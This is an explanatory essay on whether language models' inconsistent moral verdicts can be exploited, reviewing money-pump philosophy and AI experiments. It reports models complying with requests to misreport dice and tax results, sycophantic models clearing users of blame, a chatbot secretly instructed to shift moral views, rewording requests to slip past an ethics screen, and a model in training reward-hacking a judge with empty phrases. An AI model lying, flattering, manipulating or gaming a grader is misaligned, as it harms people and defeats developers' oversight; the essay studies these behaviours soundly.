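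Other participants had a simple computer program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75 percent were honest when they had to write down what the program should report for each number. The share fell to about half when they chose example data for the program to learn from, and to about 15 percent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The researchers suggest that the dial let people get false reports without having to ask for them.

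A later experiment used language models, which can at least state that lying is wrong. Researchers gave human agents and four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) instructions that people had written in ordinary language. They added a tax task, in which people declared money they had earned and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. When asked to cheat as much as possible, the models complied about 95 percent of the time on the die task and about 60 percent on the tax task. Human agents complied between 25 and 40 percent of the time, although refusing cost them money.

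The people who gave these instructions gained small sums at the expense of the researchers in one task and of a charity in the other. They could have done so again as long as they had more rolls or more income to report. All four models are from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different today.

The experiments also tested whether the models would stop cheating when reminded that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, a message based on values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic profess. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating at dice, but the other three models still cheated more often than not. What worked best was ending the user's instructions with an explicit rule forbidding the models to misreport the die.

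A model that falsifies a report after seeing this reminder is much like one that condemns lying and then advises someone to lie. But the adversary profits from the false report, and would profit just as much if the model had no objection to lying. The conflict mostly hurts people who relied on the principle, such as a manager who puts a model in charge of the accounts because it said it would never falsify them.

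Delegating to a model doesn't always make people behave worse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports experiments in which participants could secretly let a language model decide for them, and often did. Payoffs were about the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. People were also no less generous when the other side had chosen to delegate than when the model had taken over at random. These experiments involved social interactions without an explicit request to cheat, so they don't contradict the results on dice and taxes.

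### An endorsement to quote

If a model gives both answers to a moral question, anyone can keep the one that suits them and show it to somebody else. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested how such answers affect readers. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind.

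They then showed each participant one of ChatGPT's answers and one of two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the first, you can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the second, you can push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley. In the bridge dilemma, 63 percent of those who read ChatGPT's case for sacrificing one person to save five thought pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25 percent of those who read its case against.

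Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. Most of them also didn't notice that the advice influenced them, since 80 percent said they would have judged the same way without it. Only 67 percent thought the same of the other participants. These results describe readers who paid attention, because the researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was.

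The participants read a transcript instead of talking to ChatGPT, so the experiment is a good model of someone quoting ChatGPT to another person. A person who wanted approval for the sacrifice could have asked ChatGPT repeatedly until it agreed, then shown only that answer to a reader who had no way of knowing about the others.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge dilemma with 1,269 people and removed ChatGPT's arguments from some of the answers. With the arguments, 70 percent approved of pushing when ChatGPT advised it and 27 percent when it advised against it. With only the recommendation, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so a person who quotes a model to persuade others apparently needs only its conclusion.

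The researchers think that people take such advice because it gives them an easy way out of a dilemma. Armstrong makes a similar point about people who get nervous about uncertainty. If a trader charges them to remove it, he says, most feel at the time that they are paying for a service, and afterwards that the trader has pumped them for money. Someone who takes a chatbot's word on a hard question may well feel helped, but whether she has lost anything depends on what she does next.

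These answers are old, and the second paper reports that by then ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took a side. But the researchers warned in 2023 that everyday dilemmas are harder to recognise, and that people had already found ways to make ChatGPT break its rules.

Later work confirms that a model's advice can change moral judgments, but the effect varies. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tested Japanese participants and included a comparison group that got no advice, in which about half approved of switching the trolley and 22.5 percent approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge. Advice written by GPT-4 changed judgments about switching but had no significant effect on judgments about pushing, where Krügel and colleagues had found a large effect. Ikeda suggests that decisions based on strong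 negative emotions are harder to influence. The comparison is slightly uneven because the group without advice came from a separate survey in which everyone answered all the questions.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that people's moral judgments changed substantially after they read counterarguments from a language model. But the study did not include counterarguments from humans, so it doesn't show whether the model had more influence than a person would have.

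The operator of a chatbot can go further and choose which side it argues. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics.

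The persuading chatbot moved judgments in both directions. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and later to 4.7. Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less.

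These effects may be overstated. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so it always pushed towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way even if nobody argues. The neutral conversations don't rule out this explanation, because their ratings averaged about 5.5 and had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues say that further checks did rule it out.

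In both kinds of experiment, the person whose judgment changes may bear the loss, along with anyone affected by what she then does. An adversary can also use the same quoted answer on many readers with no extra work, gaining once from each.

People also use models' verdicts to justify their conduct to themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 Reddit stories whose narrators the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the narrator was not at fault in 51 percent of cases. Forum users can misjudge a story, but a model that tends to side with whoever is asking may give conflicting verdicts on the same quarrel, clearing each party when they describe it in separate conversations.

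This affects what people are willing to do. In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed them or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The affirming model also mentioned the other person less often.

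The other person in the quarrel bears most of this loss, since he may never get his apology. The user may also lose a friend, though she comes away satisfied. Participants rated the affirming answers about 9 percent better, trusted the model that gave them more and were more willing to use it again. The company that runs the model therefore gains a returning customer, though nobody set out to exploit an inconsistency. The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports similar results from three experiments with 2,405 people.

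### A high score in training

Developers sometimes use one model to grade another during training. The model in training writes a great many answers, a judge model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. No human adversary needs to be involved, because the training process itself finds answers that score well.

Random inconsistency in the judge does little harm here. Suppose the judge passes good answers 90 percent of the time and worthless ones 5 percent of the time, and its errors are random. Good answers still get far more reward on average, so training favours them. Marta could stop after one lucky approval, but training runs over many attempts, so the occasional lucky scores for worthless answers average out.

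A reliable mistake is much worse. If the judge passes one kind of worthless answer every time, that answer scores 100 percent, more than a good answer does, and training will favour it. Even if the judge is right about every other worthless answer, this one mistake can ruin the training if training happens to produce that kind of answer.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an experiment in which something like this happened. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a correct solution. The model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases with no reasoning after them. The judge consistently gave these a positive score, and the training run collapsed.

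So the training process exploited a mistake that the judge made consistently. Inconsistency between wordings matters because it creates weaknesses for the process to find, such as a phrase that passes when a similar one fails. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of a list of known weaknesses in judge models a model will come to exploit when it trains against a particular judge. Its title refers to predicting this before training, which would let a developer repair the judge first.

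The developer bears the immediate loss, in wasted computing and a model that has learned the wrong thing. If nobody notices, users lose too. The gain can recur throughout training, because scoring an answer doesn't change the judge. In that respect, this case is the closest of these to a strong money pump, although nobody trades anything and the model in training doesn't return to where it started.

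*Which Loopholes Get Found?* warns that the same knowledge could help someone cheat in an evaluation scored by a judge model. In that case there is an adversary, such as a company that wants its product to look better than it is, and its customers and competitors bear the loss.

I have found no experiment of this kind in which the judge scored moral verdicts. The problem could easily be worse there, because a judge given a correct solution still rewarded empty phrases, and a moral dilemma usually comes without a correct solution.

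### Replies as policies

Many of these gains depend on the model treating each message on its own. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, the company asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to find the best reply to all of them. Since so many people write to Claude, its decisions are "more like *policies* than individual choices".

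A model can be justified in refusing a user who means no harm. If a reply is worth $1 to each of 999 innocent users but lets a thousandth do $5,000 of damage to someone else, refusing is the better policy. Anthropic says that some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one user in a million would misuse them. It says others are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because those people could do little damage or the help is valuable to the rest.

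Anthropic's exercise imagines many people sending the same message, but Marta sends 20 wordings herself. A screen could choose the best reply to each wording and still make a mistake on one, and one mistake is all she needs. Anthropic says that thinking in terms of policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. But if each piece arrives in a new conversation, the model may have no record of the others.

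The mix of people who send a message also changes once it is known to work. Suppose 1,000 people use a certain wording and one of them means harm. If 100 more people with bad intentions start using it, 101 of the 1,100 senders now mean harm, or about 9 percent. A reply that was a good policy before may then be a bad one, even though the message is the same.

A firm rule can remove the reward for searching for a wording that works. If a model refuses a certain kind of request under every wording, an adversary gains nothing by trying 20 more. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, because rules can't cover every situation and give bad results when followed rigidly. But it accepts that rules make more sense where flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model, and it sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create biological weapons. Such a rule works only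 if the model recognises the request in whatever form it comes.

Anthropic also tells Claude that it doesn't have to act as the last line of defence, because the company and the businesses using the model can have their own safeguards. In Marta's case, the screen judges one wording at a time, but the hospital can see all 20, so it could keep every rejected proposal and check new ones against them.

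## If nobody profits, is the inconsistency still a fault?

In each scheme so far, somebody stood to gain from a model's inconsistency. The broker wanted his fees and Marta wanted her approval. But GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave circular verdicts on the same three everyday wrongs in an experiment, and nobody made money from it. Many defenders of money-pump arguments would say that such verdicts are faulty anyway, because they think the exploiter only makes the fault easier to see.

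### The exploiter as a dramatic device

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis on the same question about Dutch books. Lewis pointed out that swindlers are rare and that a victim who spots one can walk away. He thought the fault was that anyone open to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction. Holding such opinions "may or may not be risky, but it is in any case irrational".

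For example, the forecaster that gives rain and no rain 60 percent each values the two tickets separately at a total of $1.20, although the pair is certain to pay exactly $1. On Lewis's view, this is a fault even if nobody sells the forecaster a ticket.

Gustafsson made a similar point about money pumps in 2013. As Levy reports the argument, the threat of losing money is only a dramatic device, and the flaw is just as clear without it. Suppose the dean puts all three contracts on his desk and tells the candidate to sign one. He asks for no bribes and makes no further offers. Whichever contract she signs, she would rather have another, because she prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B.

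The usual defences don't apply to this version. The candidate makes only one choice, so she has no later offers to foresee and doesn't need a plan. Gustafsson therefore dismissed the objections about foresight and planning as irrelevant.

Gustafsson's later book returns to sequences of offers, but it still faults the preferences. Some critics say the candidate does nothing irrational when she pays $20 at the start of the Upfront Money Pump, because she can't make her later self turn down B and C. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given her preferences, but he says their cyclic structure is why she can't rely on herself to refuse.

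### Levy's reply

Levy thinks the old objections come back in a new form. The single-choice version assumes that the candidate's preferences between pairs of contracts settle how she ranks them when all three are on offer. Gustafsson's defence is that she must sign one, and that she prefers another contract to whichever one she signs. But she has that preference when those two are the only contracts on offer, and it doesn't follow that she has it when all three are.

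Levy says that people's choices often depend on which alternatives are available, as they do for John Broome's reluctant mountaineer. He would choose the Alps over staying at home only to avoid looking like a coward, but if he is also offered Rome, he can happily go there, because that will make him look cultured. Levy concludes that inescapable regret is as rare as corrupt deans. When the candidate does risk such regret, she can avoid it by picking at random, or by any other method that doesn't compare options in pairs. She could avoid the dean's original scheme just as easily by thinking ahead.

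Levy claims only that neither version of the argument shows why cyclic preferences would be irrational, not that they are rational. Someone who escapes in these ways may be as irrational as before.

His reply seems stronger for the mountaineer than for the candidate. Adding Rome to the list lets the mountaineer avoid the Alps without looking like a coward, whereas adding a third contract doesn't change the rank or salary in the other two. Suppose the candidate signs A and is content with it while B is still on the desk. If the dean then puts B away, the candidate will want to exchange A for C, although neither contract has changed.

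### Deciding one thing at a time

Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that Dutch books and money pumps both work only against people who decide on each offer separately. The forecaster would turn down the two rain tickets if it considered them as a package, because together they cost $1.20 and are certain to pay only $1.

He also doubts that it must be contradictory to value each ticket at 60 cents and the pair at $1, because a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. A knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and fork are more useful than two knives. This would answer Lewis, though it is harder to accept for tickets that pay in dollars.

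Rabinowicz therefore thinks these arguments support having coherent beliefs and preferences only if you make your decisions one at a time. Most of us decide that way because considering everything together is hard, and committing our future selves is even harder.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that a person caught by a persistent exploiter never turns down a better option. At the first offer, she can't choose to refuse every offer, because she can only predict her later choices. Levi compared her losses to a tax on her preferences, and being open to a tax doesn't make anyone irrational. Rabinowicz replies with a slightly different case, in which she could settle the whole series of choices at the start but deals with each offer as it comes. She then misses a better option that was available to her.

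Levi did think cyclic preferences are irrational, but for a reason close to Gustafsson's. He thought nobody can choose rationally from a set where every option is worse than some other. Rabinowicz disagrees here too. He calls a cycle *benign* if at least one option is still worth choosing when all of them are available, and *vicious* if none is. A person's preferences between pairs don't determine whether her cycle is benign or vicious. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), which introduced the persistent exploiter, he had already questioned whether exploitability proves irrationality.

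Rabinowicz also describes a loss from which nobody profits, and we can adapt his example to the café chain and its agent's cycle of three suppliers. Suppose a broker offers to *pay* the chain $20 for each switch, first from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A. The agent judges C worse than A and puts ethics before cost, so it refuses the first switch. If it had accepted all three, the chain would have been back with A and $60 richer. The chain is therefore worse off than it could have been, even though the broker has taken nothing from it.

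### Dutch books without the betting

In 1996, David Christensen tried to remove betting from the Dutch book argument. According to *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, he first observed that a belief is connected to much more than bets. A man who is confident that his partner loves him may bet on it, but he will also feel joy and make plans. If he were no longer disposed to bet but everything else stayed the same, he would still have the belief. An argument about beliefs therefore can't assume that people will bet on them.

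Even if people's beliefs very reliably lead them to make the matching bets, incoherent beliefs may not produce the guaranteed loss. In the post's example, someone has 1,000 slightly incoherent beliefs, each of which leads to the matching bet 99 percent of the time. If these chances are independent, all 1,000 bets happen together only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the guaranteed loss hardly ever occurs.

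Christensen's solution was to ask which bets a person should consider fair, instead of which they will accept. A degree of belief makes certain bets fair, whether or not the believer ever places one. If someone's beliefs make each bet in a set fair, and the set guarantees a loss, the beliefs are at fault.

The post argues that this version is self-defeating. It describes Joachim, who is 60 percent confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30 percent confident that she is an astrophysicist. If these beliefs are irrational, Joachim should correct them before betting, and he would then have no reason to take the losing bets.

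A defender could not fix the argument by claiming only that each belief gives Joachim *some* reason to bet, because good beliefs can also give reasons that lead to a loss when someone acts on them one at a time. If you believe that a car is two years old, you have some reason to pay £5,000 for it. If you also believe that it has done 200,000 miles, you have some reason to sell it for £500. Doing both would cost you £4,500, yet there is nothing wrong with believing both things.

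These are good objections to deriving the fault from the bets, but they don't make Joachim's opinions consistent. Those opinions were plainly inconsistent before anyone mentioned betting, because nobody can be an astrophysicist and an activist without being an astrophysicist. We can see that the two beliefs about the car are consistent and Joachim's are not without working out what anyone would lose.

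### Does this reading suit moral verdicts better?

If the fault lies in the opinions themselves, many of the obstacles to pumping a model no longer matter. The inconsistency is then a fault even if the model has no budget, nothing to trade and no memory of its earlier answers.

The inconsistency may be a fault even if the model isn't an agent. If "worse than" is transitive, at least one of the model's three verdicts about the military targets is false, and that would be true even if three different people had given them. Similarly, if two descriptions of the couple's quarrel over Earl Grey contain the same facts, "he was at fault" and "nobody was at fault" can't both be right. So we can criticise the advice without deciding whether a model has preferences, or whether two conversations belong to the same agent.

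This is a weaker charge than irrationality, since everyone who gives a lot of moral advice gets some of it wrong. The conflict shows that at least one of the verdicts is wrong, but not which one or whether the error is serious.

Gustafsson's single choice carries over less easily. If the commander puts all three targets to the model at once, then whichever one it recommends, there is another that it judged less bad when it compared just the two. But Levy's answer is available here too, since the model might reach a stable and sensible verdict when it considers all three together. Wasson and colleagues asked only about pairs, so we don't know whether their models' cycles were benign or vicious in Rabinowicz's sense.

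### Profit as a measuring stick

Researchers can also use exploitability as a measure of inconsistency without claiming that anyone will be exploited. Andrews and Sarkar did this with stock forecasts. They divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked models for the probability of each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three ranges, such as "the return falls in the lowest range" or "it falls in one of the middle two". In the basic test, they asked each question in a separate session. Including variations on this test, they collected 365,100 answers from fifteen models.

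In their example of an especially incoherent forecast, the model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167, which is 0.0334 more than the sum of the two. An arbitrageur who can stake $1 in total spreads it equally over three bets, so his profit is a third of that gap, or about $0.0111.

The same number also measures how far the forecast is from being coherent. If we raise each of the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 and lower the large one by 0.0111, we get 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent apart from rounding. No smaller adjustment would be enough. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the largest guaranteed profit always equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the furthest that any one probability moves. We could describe the measure in terms of this distance and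 never mention bets, so it doesn't matter that nobody can trade on the forecasts.

GPT-OSS-120B did best on this measure, ahead of much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This ranking may not hold outside stock forecasts.

GPT-OSS-120B's remaining incoherence wasn't due to chance, since 95 percent of its answers were the same all five times the researchers asked. Irrelevant remarks increased it. Mentioning that the asker's phone battery was at 70 percent had a smaller effect than saying that their gut feeling was around 70 percent. But the incoherence almost vanished when the researchers asked all 14 questions at once. Rabinowicz's account would lead us to expect this, because the model could then consider the questions together rather than separately.

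*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* suggests why the wording of a question can change a model's answer. Suppose half the writers in a model's training text think eating meat is wrong and half think it isn't. The first group wrote 60 percent of the formal texts and 40 percent of the informal ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "eating meat is wrong" a probability of 60 percent when the question is formal and 40 percent when it is informal. As with the two prices on rain, a trader could make 20 cents on a $1 ticket, whether or not eating meat is wrong. More training text wouldn't remove the difference, since the model's predictions are already exact.

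A person who asks a chatbot whether eating meat is wrong can word the question freely, and their choice of wording is no evidence about the answer. The wording still affects the model's answer because training rewards the model for imitating authors and never compares its answers to two wordings of the same question. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* accepts that style in the training text is evidence of who is writing, but this does not justify letting the wording of a question change the moral verdict.

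The paper's experiments used small models. Their probabilities were close to coherent when the question format stayed the same, but a bettor could earn up to 0.15 per unit staked by betting across formats or on negated statements.

A model can score low on any such measure and still have terrible judgment. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Likewise, a model that calls every act permissible never contradicts itself. In the stock study, the more coherent models did tend to be more accurate, but the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence.

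### What would a moral version need?

This kind of measure would be very useful for moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers, because it works without an answer key. Andrews and Sarkar could score forecasts of stock returns ten years ahead without waiting for the outcome.

It does need known logical relations between the questions. Andrews recommends building the questions so that these relations are certain from the start.

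This seems feasible within a single dilemma. In the Reddit quarrels, either the narrator alone was at fault, only the other person was, everyone was, or no one was. These four possibilities work like the four ranges of stock returns. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 that the narrator alone was at fault, 0.20 that everyone was, and 0.62 that the narrator was at least partly at fault. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.12, so the score would be at least 0.04. The calculation works even though nobody could ever settle a bet on who was to blame for the quarrel over tea.

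Relations *between* dilemmas are harder to establish. If the boyfriend was wrong to question his girlfriend's tea, logic doesn't determine whether another man was wrong to question his brother's third beer. A researcher would first have to decide that the two cases are alike in every way that matters, which is itself a moral judgment. A model could then get a bad coherence score just for disagreeing with the researcher. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* has the same limit, since its standard applies only to wordings that the people deploying the model have declared equivalent. Few people would object to treating a formal and an informal question as equivalent, but they might well object if one version were a confession and the other an outsider's report.

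Changes in moral verdicts also have no common scale, unlike errors in probability, where an error of 0.01 in one forecast is comparable to an error of 0.01 in another. If a model's verdicts change on both a boy who traps stray cats and a man who makes a rude remark, a simple count treats the two changes as equally bad.

Seror's method uses points on the rating scale as an artificial unit in place of money. But a point of agreement about white lies need not carry the same moral weight as a point about something more serious, so the score measures how consistent the choices are, not how much a contradiction matters.

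### Conflicts that may not be mistakes

Some conflicts between verdicts disappear once we consider the model's options. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) tested models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families in two ways. In one, a model chose among six courses of action, each based on a different moral foundation, such as authority or sanctity. In the other, it agreed or disagreed with a single course of action. GPT-4o rarely chose the action based on sanctity from the six, but agreed with it comparatively often when it was presented alone.

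That is consistent, because someone can like fish and still order something else when there are other dishes on the menu. Llama 3 70B's answers are harder to excuse, because it often chose the authority-based action from the six options but disagreed with that action when it was presented alone. It may have found that action the least bad of six poor options, but this explanation fails if it agreed with any of the others when they were presented alone.

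The economist Amartya Sen gave well-known examples of reasonable choices that depend on which other options are available. A polite guest takes an apple from a basket of two but leaves the last one. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. In the first example, the extra apple makes it polite to take one, and in the second, the visitor learns something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

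Moral verdicts may depend on the available options even more than manners do. Suppose you can save a child from a burning house only by risking your life. Many people think you may stay outside, though going in would be better. Now suppose there are two children, and you could save both at no more risk than saving one. Going in and saving only one would then be wrong, though you may still stay outside. So if a model rates saving one child above saving none in the first case, but in the second rates saving only one as wrong and staying outside as permissible, it is probably responding well to the situation.

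Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels offer a more radical defence. They have argued that "better than" is itself not transitive, so a cycle of verdicts could be correct. One of their arguments starts with a year of agony. Five years of slightly milder pain seems worse, and twenty-five years of pain that is slightly milder again seems worse still. If we carry on like this, we eventually reach an ache so faint that the sufferer barely notices it, lasting for an immense time. Every step seems to make things worse, yet many people feel sure that the faint ache is not as bad as the year of agony.

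Temkin explains this by saying that different considerations can matter in different comparisons. When two pains are about equally intense, how long they last decides which is worse, but not when one is torture and the other is barely noticeable. The cycle of verdicts about the three military targets could have the same structure, since each verdict rests on its own respectable reason.

Most philosophers reject this conclusion. Broome holds that transitivity is part of what comparatives mean, so "better than" cannot form a cycle, just as "taller than" cannot. On his view, at least one of the judgments about pain must be mistaken, however convincing it seems. The dispute is still open, and it affects how we should treat a model's cycles. If Temkin and Rachels are right, training a model to rank all wrongs on one scale could replace one of three true verdicts with a false one.

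But this defence covers very few of the inconsistencies that researchers have found. It requires that the reasons for each verdict come from the acts compared, and the order in which a questioner mentions two wrongs has no bearing on which is worse. So the defence might cover the few cycles that Wasson and colleagues found in both orders, but it can't cover Grok's near-reversal of its own ranking.

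### Treating like cases alike

People also have a moral reason to want consistent verdicts, independent of the theory of rational choice. A judge who fines one driver and lets another off for the same offence treats the first driver unfairly, even if no one gains from the difference.

Suppose two nurses, Ana and Tom, submit the same harmless plan to the hospital's ethics screen. It approves Ana's and rejects Tom's because Tom described the plan in the third person. Tom has a legitimate complaint even if nobody has exploited the screen. He can ask why it approved Ana's plan and not his, and the hospital has no answer it could defend.

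The source of the variation matters for this complaint. If the screen answers at random, Tom at least had the same chance as Ana. A lottery can be a fair way to share something scarce, such as school places, but the hospital doesn't need one because it can approve every harmless plan. Variation that depends on wording could be worse than chance, because it might count against the same people every time, such as those who write in a second language.

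Consistency alone wouldn't satisfy Tom. A screen that rejected both plans would treat the two nurses alike, but it would leave Ana worse off and Tom no better off. The complaint is also weaker when the verdict is only private advice. If two friends ask a chatbot about similar quarrels and it blames one and clears the other, it has probably given one of them bad advice, but it is less clear that it has been unfair to either. The case for consistency gets stronger as more people's jobs, benefits or reputations depend on a single model's verdicts.

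This moral reason applies to different verdicts from the ones money-pump arguments are about. A model whose verdicts on three different military targets form a cycle hasn't treated two like cases differently, so nobody has Tom's complaint against it. But a model may well have treated like cases differently if its verdict on a quarrel changes when the narrator changes from "I" to "the main person". Such changes are far more common than cycles.

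## Does being exploited make an agent more consistent?

Someone who keeps losing money because of her cyclic preferences has a reason to change them. Some people expect the same pressure to make advanced AI systems consistent. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) traces this idea to Steve Omohundro, who suggested it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* begins with the underlying question of why an AI would care which decision theory is popular with academics.

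The popular theory is expected utility theory, which scores an option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent's preferences fit such a scoring if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Two are transitivity and independence, the rule Ben broke when he paid to exchange his ticket. The third, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent prefer one or be indifferent between them. The fourth, continuity, requires roughly that no outcome be so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for the sake of something better.

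The argument is that someone can exploit an agent that breaks these axioms by offering it a series of trades that together guarantee it a loss. Developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, and a competent system doesn't waste its resources, so advanced AI will satisfy the axioms. If this is right, the cycles in current AI models' moral verdicts are a defect that further development will remove.

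### A rule that stops the pump

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives conditions under which an agent's preferences can be represented by numerical scores, but it doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book theorem involves losses, but it restricts an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but they rest on assumptions that may be false of an AI.

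Thornley's main example is completeness. The woman who can't rank an apple against an orange has incomplete preferences, and two swaps that she doesn't mind can leave her with a bruised apple instead of a sound one. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule she can still swap the apple for the orange, but she refuses when the exploiter offers the bruised apple, because she has already given up a sound one.

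The rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C, has turned down A, and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because she turned down A, which she prefers, so she has to take C even though she prefers B. But by transitivity, she also prefers A to C. Since she prefers A to both remaining options, she would have foreseen this and kept A.

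This proof doesn't cover cycles, because it assumes transitivity. The café chain's agent followed the same rule when it kept a list of the suppliers it had given up. This saved most of the chain's money, but it made the agent act against a preference and left its preferences cyclic. So an agent can respond to exploitation by adding a rule about its trades, which largely removes the pressure to become consistent.

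Some readers replied to Thornley that an agent with such a rule and a good memory will appear to have complete preferences once it has met most of the offers people might make. He answered that it matters when the gaps close, because an agent that settles its preferences only as trades come up may never settle most of them. Another reader pointed out that memory takes resources, and that an agent surrounded by clever adversaries may not be free to turn offers down. The point about memory is serious for language models, which do not retain their refusals between conversations.

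Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to predict an AI's behaviour. For that purpose, he defines a preference as a disposition to choose. Thornley asks whether the AI will really decide by maximising expected utility, which is a different question.

### Is it worth being unexploitable?

Bales rejects the prediction for other reasons, one of which is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a one in ten chance of disaster, and also a penny to avoid a one in a billion chance. This may be unwise, but it doesn't expose the agent to a certain loss.

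His more important objection is that immunity to money pumps may not be worth what an agent must give up to get it. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which produces a cycle if a board's three members hold the three orderings in Goldstein's simplest example. Boards keep voting, presumably because the cycles rarely harm them or because voting has other advantages.

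Immunity to money pumps also has limited benefits. A preference cycle does no harm unless somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and controls the goods involved. A swindler can still cheat an agent with perfectly consistent preferences by lying to it. Language models are easier targets than boards in one respect, because anyone can question them in private as often as they like. But in the earlier examples, most of the people who gained from a model's answers didn't need a cycle either.

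Becoming consistent also has drawbacks. The effort could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of the stock market, and checking every choice against every other soon takes too much computation. Bales describes another drawback for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and considers building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would regard this as paying for the worse option, which gives it a reason not to remove the cycle.

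Bales concludes that exploitation might still push advanced AI towards consistency, mainly in situations it meets often and in which others are likely to exploit it. This much weaker prediction seems right. Few people have a reason to trade with a model over whether traps for stray cats are worse than graffiti on a courthouse, so a cycle in its verdicts on such questions could last a long time.

### What happened when people were pumped

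Economists have tested how exploitation affects people. Most of their experiments use *preference reversal*, a common inconsistency between what people choose and what they say things are worth. Suppose Priya can have an 80 percent chance of $10 or a 10 percent chance of $80. She chooses the safer bet, but when asked what each bet is worth, she says $7 for the safer one and $9 for the long shot.

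An experimenter can pump her by selling her the long shot for $9, letting her swap it for the safer bet, and buying that back for $7. She again holds neither bet, but she has lost $2.

*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews what happens to people in Priya's position. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), Chu and Chu made participants carry out losing trades of this kind whenever their choices and valuations conflicted. The participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they did the same with new pairs of bets.

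In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the lesson carried over to choices where no one could lose money, including hypothetical lotteries over experiences in nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering the value they put on the long shot. Priya would do the same by saying the long shot was worth less than $7 and still choosing the safer bet.

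A later experiment by Cherry and Shogren suggests that people don't have to lose anything to become more consistent. According to Loomes and colleagues, teaching them about money pumps with made-up examples was enough. Real and hypothetical pumping also tended to lower the values that people later put on other unlikely prizes, even when there was no second bet to be inconsistent with. People may have learned to distrust long shots in general, as well as to make their answers agree.

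These results don't show that ordinary markets have the same effect. A participant who loses money within minutes of giving an answer can easily see what went wrong, but Loomes and colleagues point out that such transparent pumping is rare outside confidence tricks. They think people avoid these tricks more through simple habits, like ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, than through consistent preferences.

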